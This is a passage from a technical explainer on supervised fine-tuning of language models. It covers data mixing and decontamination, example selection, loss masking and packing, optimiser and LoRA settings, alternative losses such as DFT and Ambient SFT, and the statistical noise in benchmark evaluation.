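| + safety | 40.9 | 40.9 | 33.0 | 74.2 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
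| + SYNTHETIC-2 | 47.3 | 53.4 | 26.9 | 82.0 | 39.6 | 39.7 |

Adding persona-based instructions almost doubled the IFEval score, from 35.7 to 70.4, and raised the average from 39.2 to 45.9, but the HumanEval score fell from 35.4 to 25.0. A developer would almost certainly keep this data for a general assistant but might reject it for a coding assistant. More than half of the rise in the average came from IFEval, so the average depends on which tests the team included.

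HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a fall of 10.4 points means 17 more failures. The MBPP score fell by less than a point. Still, four of the five additions lowered the HumanEval score, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. All the coding examples were still included, but they made up a smaller share of the training data. The additions also made the training sets up to twice as large, so some of the gains may come from more training rather than the type of data.

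The team found that each dataset helped on at least one test and, by that lenient standard, included at least part of every one. When they replaced the base mix's coding data with a set from Nvidia, HumanEval fell by 12.8 points and MBPP by 8.5. The only gain was 2 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Ettinger and colleagues elsewhere estimate that GPQA scores typically vary by about 1.5 points between runs of the same model. The final mix included 113,777 examples from the Nvidia set. The set may have worked better alongside other coding data than in place of it, but the experiment didn't test that.

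### Removing test questions

A model that has trained on a test question may simply remember the answer. Olmo's team therefore compared its training data with its test sets using 8-grams, which are runs of eight tokens. They removed a training example if it contained at least half of the 8-grams in a test question.

A test question of 27 tokens, for example, has 20 different 8-grams, since one can start at each of the first 20 tokens. A training example that contains ten or more of them must be removed. If one token in the middle of the question has been changed, eight of the 8-grams no longer match, but the other 12 are enough to detect the copy. Changing the 9th and 18th tokens breaks 16 of them and leaves four, which is too few to detect it.

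A translation or a word problem with new names and numbers could therefore get through. A stricter threshold would catch more of these but also remove more harmless examples. Even at one half, the team had to make exceptions for stock phrases and for strings of single-character mathematical symbols, which often match by coincidence.

### Which examples suit the base model

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,070 models to find out what makes a dataset useful. They used 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters and ten English datasets, usually with 1,000 examples from each. They reported results mainly for ten of the base models.

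Alpaca and UltraChat, a set of model-written conversations, improved results fairly consistently. FLAN's data lowered most scores, but not those on Natural Questions, a test whose training questions were part of that data. LIMA's carefully chosen examples didn't improve results substantially, although crowdworkers had liked the original LIMA model's answers. Most of the tests in this study scored correctness rather than style. The effect of a dataset also varied considerably between base models.

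The best predictor of improvement was the perplexity of the training data under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model. Datasets with low perplexity tended to bring larger gains, and perplexity predicted those gains better than the length of the examples or how close their topics were to the test's. Harada and colleagues suggest that a model can make better use of text whose language is already familiar to it.

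This is a correlation across only ten datasets, which also differ in author, answer length and topic, so it doesn't show that making a particular dataset more familiar would improve it. Unfamiliar text may also contain unfamiliar facts, which can cause harm of their own.

In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) tested familiarity more directly by keeping the questions fixed. Two teacher models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, answered 12,000 mathematics questions. For each student model, the researchers made one dataset from the answers that were most likely under that model and another from the least likely, then tested the resulting models on ten benchmarks.

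After one pass through the data, students of all sizes did better on nearly every benchmark when trained on likely answers. After five passes, likely answers still worked better in most comparisons for students of up to 4 billion parameters. But the 7-billion-parameter student now did better with unlikely answers on six of the ten benchmarks, worse on three and equally well on one. The 8-billion-parameter student did better with unlikely answers on nine.

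Dang and colleagues conclude that familiar answers are best for small models and short training runs, while larger models can eventually learn more from unfamiliar ones. However, the students differed in more than size. The 7-billion-parameter one was a specialist mathematics model, and the 8-billion-parameter one came from a newer generation. Since all five students were Qwen models, the familiar answers may also have come mostly from the Qwen teacher, but this is less of a concern because the researchers report similar trends in other model families.

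### Finding difficult and varied examples

Several reasoning datasets, including s1's, favour difficult, varied problems. Hard problems can be written in familiar language, so a dataset can also follow the advice to use familiar text. Jin and colleagues choose a teacher whose wording is easy for the student, then look for problems that are hard for it.

Their method, SFTProbe, avoids generating long solutions that would mostly be discarded. The teacher first writes only the opening 100 tokens of its solution to each question. These tokens usually restate the problem, and the untuned student's loss on them is a poor measure of difficulty. The researchers get a better measure from the loss of a copy of the student whose weights they have moved away from their starting values until the loss curve reaches an inflection point. The method then splits the questions from each source into an easier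 and a harder group and discards the easier one.

For the remaining questions, the teacher writes the first 1,000 tokens of a solution. SFTProbe then measures the loss of several altered copies of the student on each opening. Openings with similar patterns of loss should change the student's weights in similar ways during training, and so teach it much the same thing. The method groups openings by these patterns, draws equally from each group and has the teacher finish only the selected solutions.

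In mathematics, 5,000 examples chosen this way matched the 89,000 in OpenThoughts' mathematics dataset, and 7,500 beat them by 2.5%. SFTProbe also chose its own teacher, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing better questions. SFTProbe builds on *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026), which also selected solutions by their first tokens and beat other selection methods by up to 1.7% while being 91% more token-efficient.

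Random selection works better than these figures suggest. In medicine, training on 1,000 examples chosen by SFTProbe came within 0.6 points of training on the full set of 23,000, which closed 76% of the gap between 1,000 random examples and the full set. The random examples must therefore have been only about 2.5 points behind the full set.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, also compared their method, NAIT, with random selection. NAIT runs a few examples of a target skill through the model and records how the activity in each layer shifts between the first token and the last. It then gives the highest scores to the training examples that shift the activity furthest in the same direction. The researchers used NAIT to select examples from a version of Alpaca's data with answers by GPT-4, then tuned the old Llama-2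 7B on them.

| Training data | Average over nine tests | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.03 | 51.58 |
| Random 10% | 35.69 | 47.35 |
| NAIT's 10%, all target skills | 37.20 | 47.62 |
| NAIT's 10%, mathematics as target | 37.70 | 48.41 |

The 3.24% improvement that Chen and colleagues report is relative. The score rose by 1.17 points, from 36.03 to 37.20. Discarding 90% of the data at random lowered the score by only a third of a point on average. Programming got worse with every 10% selection in the table, so a smaller dataset can improve the average and still weaken a skill that a particular user needs.

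### What a larger dataset buys

Adding examples soon stops improving a model's style and its habit of answering, as happened with LIMA. Harada and colleagues found no consistent gain in accuracy in three of their base models when they increased the number of examples from 1,000 to 20,000. A larger set may still cover more kinds of request, which could be why Self-Instruct's ratings kept improving up to about 16,000 instructions.

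Teaching a model a narrow skill usually takes examples of that skill, and adding more tends to keep helping for longer. In mathematics, accuracy was still rising when Raghavendra and colleagues ran out of examples. Olmo 3's dataset has almost 360,000 examples of precise instructions, although a mixing experiment for Olmo 3 had already shown a large gain with no more than 100,000.

On reasoning tasks, the first thousand examples can greatly improve a capable model. Jin and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score from 3.58 to 9.14 by tuning it on 1,000 examples of solved physics problems. With 5,000 examples it scored 9.76, but the results varied so much between runs that the extra 4,000 may have added nothing. The model was already instruction-tuned, so these numbers may not hold for a base model. Yu and colleagues warn that many findings about reasoning data are correlations.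 For instance, longer solutions often come with harder problems and a different teacher.

The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned their own base model on more than two million examples, but they too reached a limit. Olmo 3 Think got worse when they continued supervised training on solutions written by Qwen3 32B, a strong open reasoning model.

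## Training the model on the examples

To train a model on a dataset of conversations, a program has to mark who wrote each message, turn the text into tokens, decide which tokens the model should learn to produce, and combine many conversations into each change to the weights. A short conversation can illustrate these steps. The system message is "Answer briefly." The user writes "Translate to French: The small dog" and the assistant replies "Le petit chien". The user then asks "And the small cat?" and the assistant replies "Le petit chat".

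### From text to a masked sequence

The program first applies a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows which text comes from the system, the user and the assistant. In Olmo 3's template, each turn starts with a special opening token, the name of the role and a line break. The text follows, and the turn ends with a special closing token and another line break.

When people use the model, it needs the same template it was trained with. The program formats the user's message, adds the opening of an assistant turn, and lets the model continue. Even a one-token mismatch can badly degrade the output. *Ambient LLMs* (Daras, Papachristou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Llama model trained with a special token at the start of every document produced degenerate output when the test software left that token out.

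Next the program builds the loss mask. The table counts each word, punctuation mark, line break and special marker as one token.

| Part of the sequence | Tokens | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| System message and its markers | 8 | 0 |
| First request and its markers | 12 | 0 |
| Opening of the first reply | 3 | 0 |
| "Le petit chien" and the closing marker | 4 | 4 |
| Line break | 1 | 0 |
| Second request and its markers | 10 | 0 |
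| Opening of the second reply | 3 | 0 |
| "Le petit chat" and the closing marker | 4 | 4 |
| Line break | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 8 |

From the first reply's opening marker to the line break after the reply, the mask is 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0. The closing marker counts toward the loss because the model ends an answer by producing it, but the opening marker doesn't because the program always supplies it. The model predicts the second reply with the whole first exchange in its context, so this conversation provides two training examples.

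The other 38 tokens still affect training because the model processes them to predict the replies. An update can therefore change how the model handles a request as well as how it writes an answer.

### Should the instruction count too?

A developer could also include the request in the loss, though the model would then practise writing users' questions, which base models already do too readily. Chatterjee and colleagues tested this on five language models and three datasets, giving instruction and response tokens different weights. The standard loss, which gives instructions no weight, often did worse than a loss that gave instructions a low to moderate weight and responses a moderate to high one.

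Including instruction tokens in the loss may help, especially when the replies are short, because they provide more text from the same domain. In the translation example, they would add 12 words and punctuation marks to a loss that covers only eight tokens. But the response-tuning experiments showed that models can learn to follow instructions without seeing any during tuning, so the benefit is unlikely to be large everywhere. Daras and colleagues' recipe, which follows Olmo 3's closely, trains on assistant turns only. A small weight on the instructions is easy to test, but there is no strong reason to make it the default.

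### Packing, batches and the update

Processors work on blocks of equal length, but conversations vary widely in length. The simplest solution is padding, which fills the space after a short conversation with dummy tokens. If a block has room for 32,768 tokens, padding the 46-token translation conversation wastes nearly all of it. Packing instead puts conversations one after another until the block is full. The same block can hold 712 copies of the translation conversation.

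When conversations are packed into one block, the model can use one user's request as context for an unrelated answer unless the program blocks attention between conversations. Daras and colleagues cut off the end of any conversation longer than the block, which removes the final closing marker that teaches the model when to stop.

Their batch has 32 blocks, or 1,048,576 tokens. If every conversation were as short as the example, the batch would hold 22,784 conversations, and 182,272 of its tokens would count toward the loss. The program runs the model on the whole batch, averages the loss over those tokens, and works backwards through the network to find the gradient, the direction to move each weight to change the loss fastest.

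Averaging over tokens gives long answers more influence, since a 1,000-token reply counts 250 times as much as a four-token reply. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similar imbalance arises inside a single answer. A worked solution has hundreds of tokens, while the decision to accept it or try again takes very few, so supervised training does little to shape that decision.

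If the gradient as a whole is larger than a set limit, the program shrinks it. An optimiser called AdamW then updates each weight w:

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the gradient keeps the same sign and size, m/√v is close to 1 and the weight moves by about η per update, which is 0.00008 at Daras and colleagues' peak learning rate.

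### Learning rate, batch size and number of passes

Ettinger and colleagues used these settings for the supervised stage of Olmo 3. The Instruct model answers without first writing out its reasoning.

| Setting | 7B Think | 32B Think | 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 45.4 billion | 45.2 billion | 3.4 billion |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tokens per batch | 1 million | 4 million | 1 million |
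| Longest sequence | 32,768 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, merged | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Processors | 64 | 256 | 8 to 64 |

Dividing the tokens by the batch size gives roughly 45,000 updates for the small Think model, 11,000 for the large one and 3,400 for Instruct. Daras and colleagues needed 3,376 updates for two passes through the Instruct data, so the token totals apparently include both passes.

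The Olmo team chose the learning rate by training with several values and testing the results on benchmarks. They then put a set of informal questions to the best candidates, since a model can score well and still be unpleasant to use. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model they kept two runs and took a weighted average of their weights:

w = a · w₁ + (1 − a) · w₂

Combining the weights of two fine-tuning runs can work because both runs started from the same base model and have not moved far from it. It would make no sense for two unrelated networks, whose corresponding weights do different jobs.

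A learning rate that suits one model may not suit another. Daras and colleagues lowered theirs from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama-3.1-8B. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, also used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama-3.1-8B, but 5 × 10⁻⁵ for four other models. Both groups raised the rate gradually at the start of training and lowered it towards the end.

Larger batches give a less noisy gradient but fewer updates per pass, which matters when the dataset is small. One per cent of the Instruct data is about 21,500 examples, which at a million tokens per batch allows only 17 updates per pass. A developer with so little data can use a smaller batch or make more passes. Daras and colleagues kept the batch size and made ten passes.

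More passes over the data have a downside. Daras and colleagues trained Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model on a tenth of the Instruct data. Going from two passes to six changed its scores as follows.

| Test | 2 passes | 6 passes |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 71.0 | 80.8 |
| MATH | 37.3 | 30.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.4 | 69.6 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 81.3 | 75.5 |
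| TriviaQA | 63.7 | 59.2 |

The best stopping point depends on what the model is for. Six passes looked better on IFEval, but even two might be too many for mathematics. It therefore makes sense to save checkpoints during training and run the same varied tests on each.

With too little training, a model still rambles, fails to stop or ignores parts of a request, and its scores on the target behaviour are still rising. With too much, its scores fall on abilities the data didn't cover, or its answers copy phrases from the training set. A rising loss on held-out examples is a warning but not a reason to stop by itself, since InstructGPT's answers kept improving long after that loss began to rise.

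### Full fine-tuning or LoRA

The update above can apply to every weight in the model or only to a few. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α is a fixed scaling factor. B usually starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 of its entries. With r = 16, B has 4,096 × 16 entries and A has 16 × 4,096, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. For each trained weight, AdamW stores two running averages in addition to the gradient. At four bytes each, these three numbers take about 201 megabytes for the full matrix and 1.6 megabytes for the adapter. The saving in computation is much smaller, because every token still has to pass through W.

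Harada and colleagues made the closest comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning, training all 12 of their base models both ways on 1,000 examples from each dataset. They mapped 757 of the tuned models by the probabilities the models gave to text. The training paths of LoRA models and fully tuned models overlapped almost perfectly on this map. However, the map's layout depended mainly on the family of the base model, and two versions of the same model could sit close together yet differ by a few points on a mathematics test.

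It would be surprising if LoRA had fallen far behind full fine-tuning on so little data. A rank-16 adapter on all the attention and MLP matrices of Llama-2 7B has about 40 million parameters. By the thresholds Donoway and colleagues found, an adapter of that size would start to fall behind at 400,000 to 4 million bits of excess description length in elicitation, and at more than 40 million bits in teaching.

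If a thousand examples of 750 tokens each had an excess of half a bit per token, the total would be 375,000 bits, just under the lowest of these limits. Olmo 3's Instruct data has about 1.7 billion tokens, so an excess of only 0.05 bits per token would total 85 million bits. These excesses are invented, but the difference in scale may explain why LoRA can match full fine-tuning on a small dataset and fall short on a large one. A developer who is unsure whether the adapter is large enough can raise its rank, which increases its size proportionally.

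### What changes inside the model

If tuning mattered only in certain layers, a developer could train just those. Harada and colleagues compared the size of the weight changes in each layer with the improvement in test scores. The changes grew larger towards the output, but across all the models their size predicted improvement best about 60% of the way from input to output. From that depth onwards, the tuned models' representations of the training text varied in more independent directions than the base models' did.

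Chopra trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model, each on a different task. He then compared the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, before and after training. He used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. After training on entailment, the similarity was 0.996 at layer 7 of 26 and 0.960 at layer 22, so the model hardly seemed to have changed.

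Comparing sparse autoencoder features gave a different result. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features. Only a few are active at once, and many have a recognisable meaning. The similarity measured on these features was 0.874 at layer 7, 0.830 at layer 13 and only 0.557 at layer 22. Training on mathematics and on refusals also changed layer 22 the most, but less strongly, with similarities of about 0.71. Some of the changed features had no obvious connection with the task.

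The two measurements are compatible because a feature switches on only above a threshold, so a small shift can turn it off. Some of the difference may come from the autoencoder, which learned its features from the original model and may describe the tuned one less accurately. A large change in activations at layer 22 does not mean that training changed the weights there the most, because changes in earlier layers carry through to later ones.

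In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that the layers between 20% and 80% of the way through stayed stable during tuning, while the final layers were highly sensitive. Training only the middle block beat standard LoRA by up to 10.2% on GSM8K with OLMo 2 7B, while updating fewer parameters.

Some evidence supports concentrating on the middle layers, including the weight changes that Harada and colleagues measured. But their finding is a correlation, and "up to 10.2%" is the best result, for one model on one test. Chopra also found that training on refusals affected earlier layers more than his other tasks did, so the best layers may depend on what the developer wants to teach. Tuning only the middle block is worth comparing with LoRA on all layers when memory is short, but the evidence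 doesn't justify freezing the other layers by default.

### Why supervised training resembles reinforcement learning

Other researchers have left the choice of weights alone and changed the loss. Their argument starts from a comparison with reinforcement learning. If r(y) is the reward for a response y to a request x, the policy gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, is

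E[ r(y) · ∇ log p(y | x) ]

E stands for the average over responses that the model itself samples, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights. Supervised fine-tuning has no samples. For a reference response y*, it moves the weights in the direction

∇ log p(y* | x)

Wu and colleagues rewrite this as an average over the model's own responses:

∇ log p(y* | x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · (1[y = y*] / p(y | x)) · ∇ log p(y | x)

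The term 1[y = y*] is 1 if the response is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, so only the reference's term remains in the sum. In that term, p(y* | x) cancels, leaving the supervised update. The formula looks like a policy gradient in which only an exact copy of the reference earns a reward, weighted by 1/p. *GFT* (2026) gives the same derivation and calls supervised training a "degenerate RL setting".

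If the model has a 1% chance of writing the reference answer, it succeeds on average once in 100 attempts, and the formula for supervised training multiplies that success by 100. Reinforcement learning with the same reward has no such multiplier, so its average update is 100 times weaker. Supervised training therefore keeps pushing the model towards answers it is very unlikely to give, whereas reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model already does.

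Supervised training pushes hardest on tokens with a low probability p, whether they are important or just an unusual choice of words. Wu and colleagues blame the 1/p weight for excessively large gradients and unstable training, but this overstates the problem. Training uses the reference answer every time instead of relying on the model to produce it by chance, and the push on a token's raw score is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1.

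### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the token's current probability:

L = −Σₜ sg(pₜ) · log pₜ

The "sg" means the program treats this factor as a constant when it computes the gradient. The push on the token's score becomes p(1 − p). Minimising −p gives the same gradient, so DFT amounts to raising the probability of the correct token rather than its logarithm. The table compares these losses with −p¹⁰, which favours likely tokens even more.

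| Probability of the target token | Push from −log p | Push from DFT or −p | Push from −p¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

In the French example from the first section, "chien" started with a probability of 0.1 and "Le" with 0.5. The ordinary loss pushes "chien" almost twice as hard as "Le", while DFT pushes "Le" almost three times as hard as "chien". DFT's weaker push on "chien" does little harm if the model has already learned the word and merely gives another phrasing a higher probability, but a model that hasn't learned the word will learn it very slowly.

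The results follow this pattern. The mathematics figures are averages over five tests, after training on 100,000 worked solutions.

| Model and test | Before tuning | Ordinary loss | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval | 62.2 | 54.9 | 67.7 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 31.2 | 36.6 | 30.1 |

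DFT did best with a model that already specialised in mathematics. On factual questions, training with DFT left the model slightly worse than before, while training with the ordinary loss improved it. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces predictions to which a model already assigns high probability, and they recommend the ordinary loss for new facts.

They also tried weighting whole responses instead of single tokens, as the derivation strictly requires. The probability of a whole response is so small that the loss almost vanished, and the average mathematics score stayed at 15.8. DFT's success therefore depends on weighting single tokens, which the theory doesn't fully justify.

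Part of the improvement in mathematics may come from DFT concentrating probability on fewer tokens. The researchers tested each model by sampling tokens from its full probability distribution, so a model that often gives a little probability to bad tokens will sometimes choose one. Concentrating the probability would help here even if the model's most likely answers were no better. A comparison in which the models always chose the most likely token would show how much this matters.

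*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of losses with eight models on 27 benchmarks. Losses such as −p and −p¹⁰ consistently beat the ordinary loss where the base model was already strong. The ordinary loss did better where the model was weak, and no loss was best in between. This suggests using the newer losses for elicitation, while the ordinary loss suits teaching. A dataset that mixes familiar mathematics with new facts could need both kinds of loss.

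### Ambient SFT

Daras and colleagues left the ordinary loss in place and added a second term that keeps the tuned model close to its base model. They call the method Ambient SFT. It depends on temperature, a number T that makes a model's probabilities more even:

p_T(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/T)

Suppose the base model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At a temperature of T = 2.5, these become 0.64, 0.25 and 0.11. The order is the same, but the ratios between them are smaller. Two models' predictions also differ less at a higher temperature. The upper bound that Daras and colleagues derive for the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/T², so at T = 2.5 it is about a sixth of its value at T = 1.

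The full loss for each token is

L = −log p(y*) + λ · KL(p_T,base ‖ p_T)

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and λ sets the weight of the KL term. In practice, three out of four training steps are ordinary. In the rest, the program runs a frozen copy of the base model on the same text and trains the new model to match the softened probabilities. This makes training about 10% slower. As T grows, the second term disappears, leaving ordinary fine-tuning. At T = 1, the method becomes distillation from the base model.

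Temperature changes how strongly the second term resists different kinds of change, but a high temperature doesn't restrict the match to coarse features of the text. Daras and colleagues prove that two models that agree exactly at one temperature agree at all of them, so the second term alone would restore the base model. The proof that a well-chosen temperature beats both extremes covers a simplified model in which only the last step learns and the base model is already close to the target.

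For the main test, the researchers tuned several base models on 1% of the Instruct data. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Version | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | TriviaQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.5 | 85.8 | 93.1 | 70.7 | 56.2 |
| Ordinary SFT | 38.7 | 80.4 | 82.5 | 65.2 | 77.1 |
| Ambient SFT | 53.5 | 87.5 | 91.5 | 69.2 | 71.7 |
| Ambient SFT, temperature set for each source | 54.5 | 85.2 | 92.7 | 68.1 | 78.6 |

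Ordinary tuning taught the model to follow instructions but lowered its other scores. Ambient SFT recovered most of those losses and raised the MATH score above the base model's, but at first it lost part of the gain in instruction following. The researchers traced this to sources in the dataset that the base model predicted badly. They raised the temperature for those sources, which reduced the base model's influence there, and the IFEval score rose above that of ordinary tuning.

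Most of the benefit seems to come from staying near the base model, whatever the method. Across eight tests on Qwen3-1.7B, Ambient SFT improved on ordinary tuning by an average of 20.3%, distillation at T = 1 by 17.0%, and a simple penalty on changing the weights by 15.3%. The temperature mattered more for reasoning. When Daras and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on about 22,000 long solutions, Ambient SFT did 3.5% better than ordinary tuning, distillation did 7.3% worse, and the weight penalty left the model slightly worse than before training.

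The size of the gain also depends on how well the ordinary run was tuned. With 1% of the data, both methods made ten passes, and Daras and colleagues' results show that ordinary tuning makes a model lose more of its other abilities with more passes. With 10% of the data, they gave the ordinary method two passes and Ambient SFT four, and the average advantage on Olmo 3 fell from 15.4% to 3.4%. With the full dataset and two passes each, it was 8.6%. A developer with a small dataset could reasonably try Ambient SFT, but should compare it with an ordinary run stopped at its best checkpoint.

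## Checking the tuned model and recognising common failures

Extra passes through the data made Olmo 3 better at following instructions but worse at mathematics, which shows why choosing between versions of a model requires several kinds of test. Comparing versions also requires a rough idea of how much each score varies by chance.

### What each kind of test measures

Answers are easiest to mark when a short program can check them. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval as an alternative to human ratings, which are slow and hard to reproduce, and to model judges, which can be biased. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum length or a keyword that must appear three times. The program checks only whether the answer follows these instructions, so a nonsensical answer can pass a minimum-length check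 if it is long enough.

IFEval has only 25 types of constraint, so developers can also train for the test. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, therefore wrote 58 new constraints and attached them to requests from real chatbot users to make IFBench, a 300-prompt test. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question. The supervised version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 72.8 on IFEval and 20.7 on IFBench.

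Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, but the new constraints also look harder. Another of their experiments gives better evidence of overfitting. They used reinforcement learning to train models on IFEval's constraints, but with numbers different from the test's, for instance allowing 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. These models consistently scored lower than models whose training included the tested range. The test was the same for all the models, so its difficulty can't explain the difference.

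A model can also satisfy the constraints but give a worse answer. Reinforcement learning on checkable constraints raised the IFBench score of Tülu's preference-tuned version from 25.5 to 44.6, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, where a model grades the answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. If a user asks for a recipe that never repeats a word, a model trained this way tends to prioritise the constraint over the quality of the recipe. Newer tests are meant to cover more of what users want. *LIFT* (2026) describes two in which experts write the criteria, up to 40 for a single prompt, and adds its own test with constraints that apply to only part of an answer.

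Task benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K score whether answers are right, so they are poor evidence of how well a model follows instructions. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), selecting a smaller, better training set improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full set gave the best scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following. A benchmark tests generalisation only if the developer kept its questions out of the training data. Claims about new kinds of task also require keeping out related tasks, as FLAN's developers did.

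Human and model judges compare whole answers, so they can assess answers with no single correct version, such as stories or advice. Their preferences may differ from the results of other tests. When Ettinger and colleagues applied preference tuning to the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, its AlpacaEval score rose from 69.1 to 78.6, but its IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

A fourth approach is to reword the request and see whether the result holds. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes IFEval++, which adds slightly altered "cousin" prompts to IFEval. The 46 models tested often succeeded on one version of a prompt and failed on another. Even a model with an independent 90% chance of success on each of five versions would get all five right only 59% of the time.

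### When a one-point gain means little

Developers usually test reasoning models with random sampling, so the same model's score varies from run to run. Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models three times each and averaged the standard deviations of their scores. If σ is that average, the difference between two single runs has standard deviation σ√2. Assuming the scores follow a normal distribution, chance alone produces a difference larger than 1.96 × σ√2 one time in 20.

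| Test | Standard deviation | Difference that chance exceeds one time in 20 | Runs of each model before a one-point gap passes that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 | 4.1 | 17 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 2.4 | 6 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.6 | 1 |

A one-point gain on MMLU is therefore probably real, but the same gain on GPQA from a single run is hardly evidence of improvement. Preference tuning raised the GPQA score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think from 55.7 to 57.6, a gain well within the range of chance. The model's IFEval score fell by 3.3 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

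Averaging n runs divides the deviation by √n. Lambert reports that the Olmo team ran LiveCodeBench, a programming test that takes little compute but gives noisy scores, ten times per model, which reduced its deviation to 0.29. He also warns that scores can shift with the batch size and with how the software splits a model across processors, so both models should run on the same set-up. Testing took between 10% and 20% of the computing budget while the team was developing the recipe for its smaller model.

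These deviations cover only repeated tests of a finished model. Retraining the model with the examples in a different random order could change the score by more. The choice of prompts also adds uncertainty. A score of 80% on 541 prompts has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 541), or 1.7 percentage points, although part of this error cancels when two models are compared on the same prompts.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. The Olmo team's main comparison for this model has 17 tests. If they were independent and nothing had changed, there would be a 58% chance that at least one difference passed the one-in-20 threshold.

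### Imitated style

People who compared Alpaca's answers with its teacher's found them about equally good, though Alpaca made up facts more often. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined this kind of imitation more closely by training GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitation answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

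The same training brought no improvement on tests of knowledge and programming. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning on broad ChatGPT conversations | After tuning on 6,000 similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model with the most imitation data and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. Asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

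The likely reason is that nearly every training example repeats ChatGPT's format, while any particular fact appears in very few. Raters without expert knowledge can see the format at once but would have to look up the facts. Gudibande and colleagues left out programming questions because crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowdworkers'.

However, the table probably overstates the changes in knowledge. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match with the reference answer, so a chatty model can lose points even when it is right. The 6,000 similar questions had answers only a few words long, so some of the gain from them may come from learning the format. The researchers suspected that conversational training conflicted with the format of the benchmarks.

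The warning sign is that judges prefer the tuned model but its accuracy stays flat. More data of the same kind is unlikely to help. In these experiments, using a larger base model and training on the task itself both improved accuracy steadily. The developer can also use harder test questions and reviewers who know the subject.

*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small models that were trained on the long reasoning of larger ones and copied its outward pattern without its logic. Some repeated themselves or kept reconsidering until they reached the length limit without giving a final answer. A developer can detect this by counting unfinished answers as well as wrong ones.

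### Invented facts

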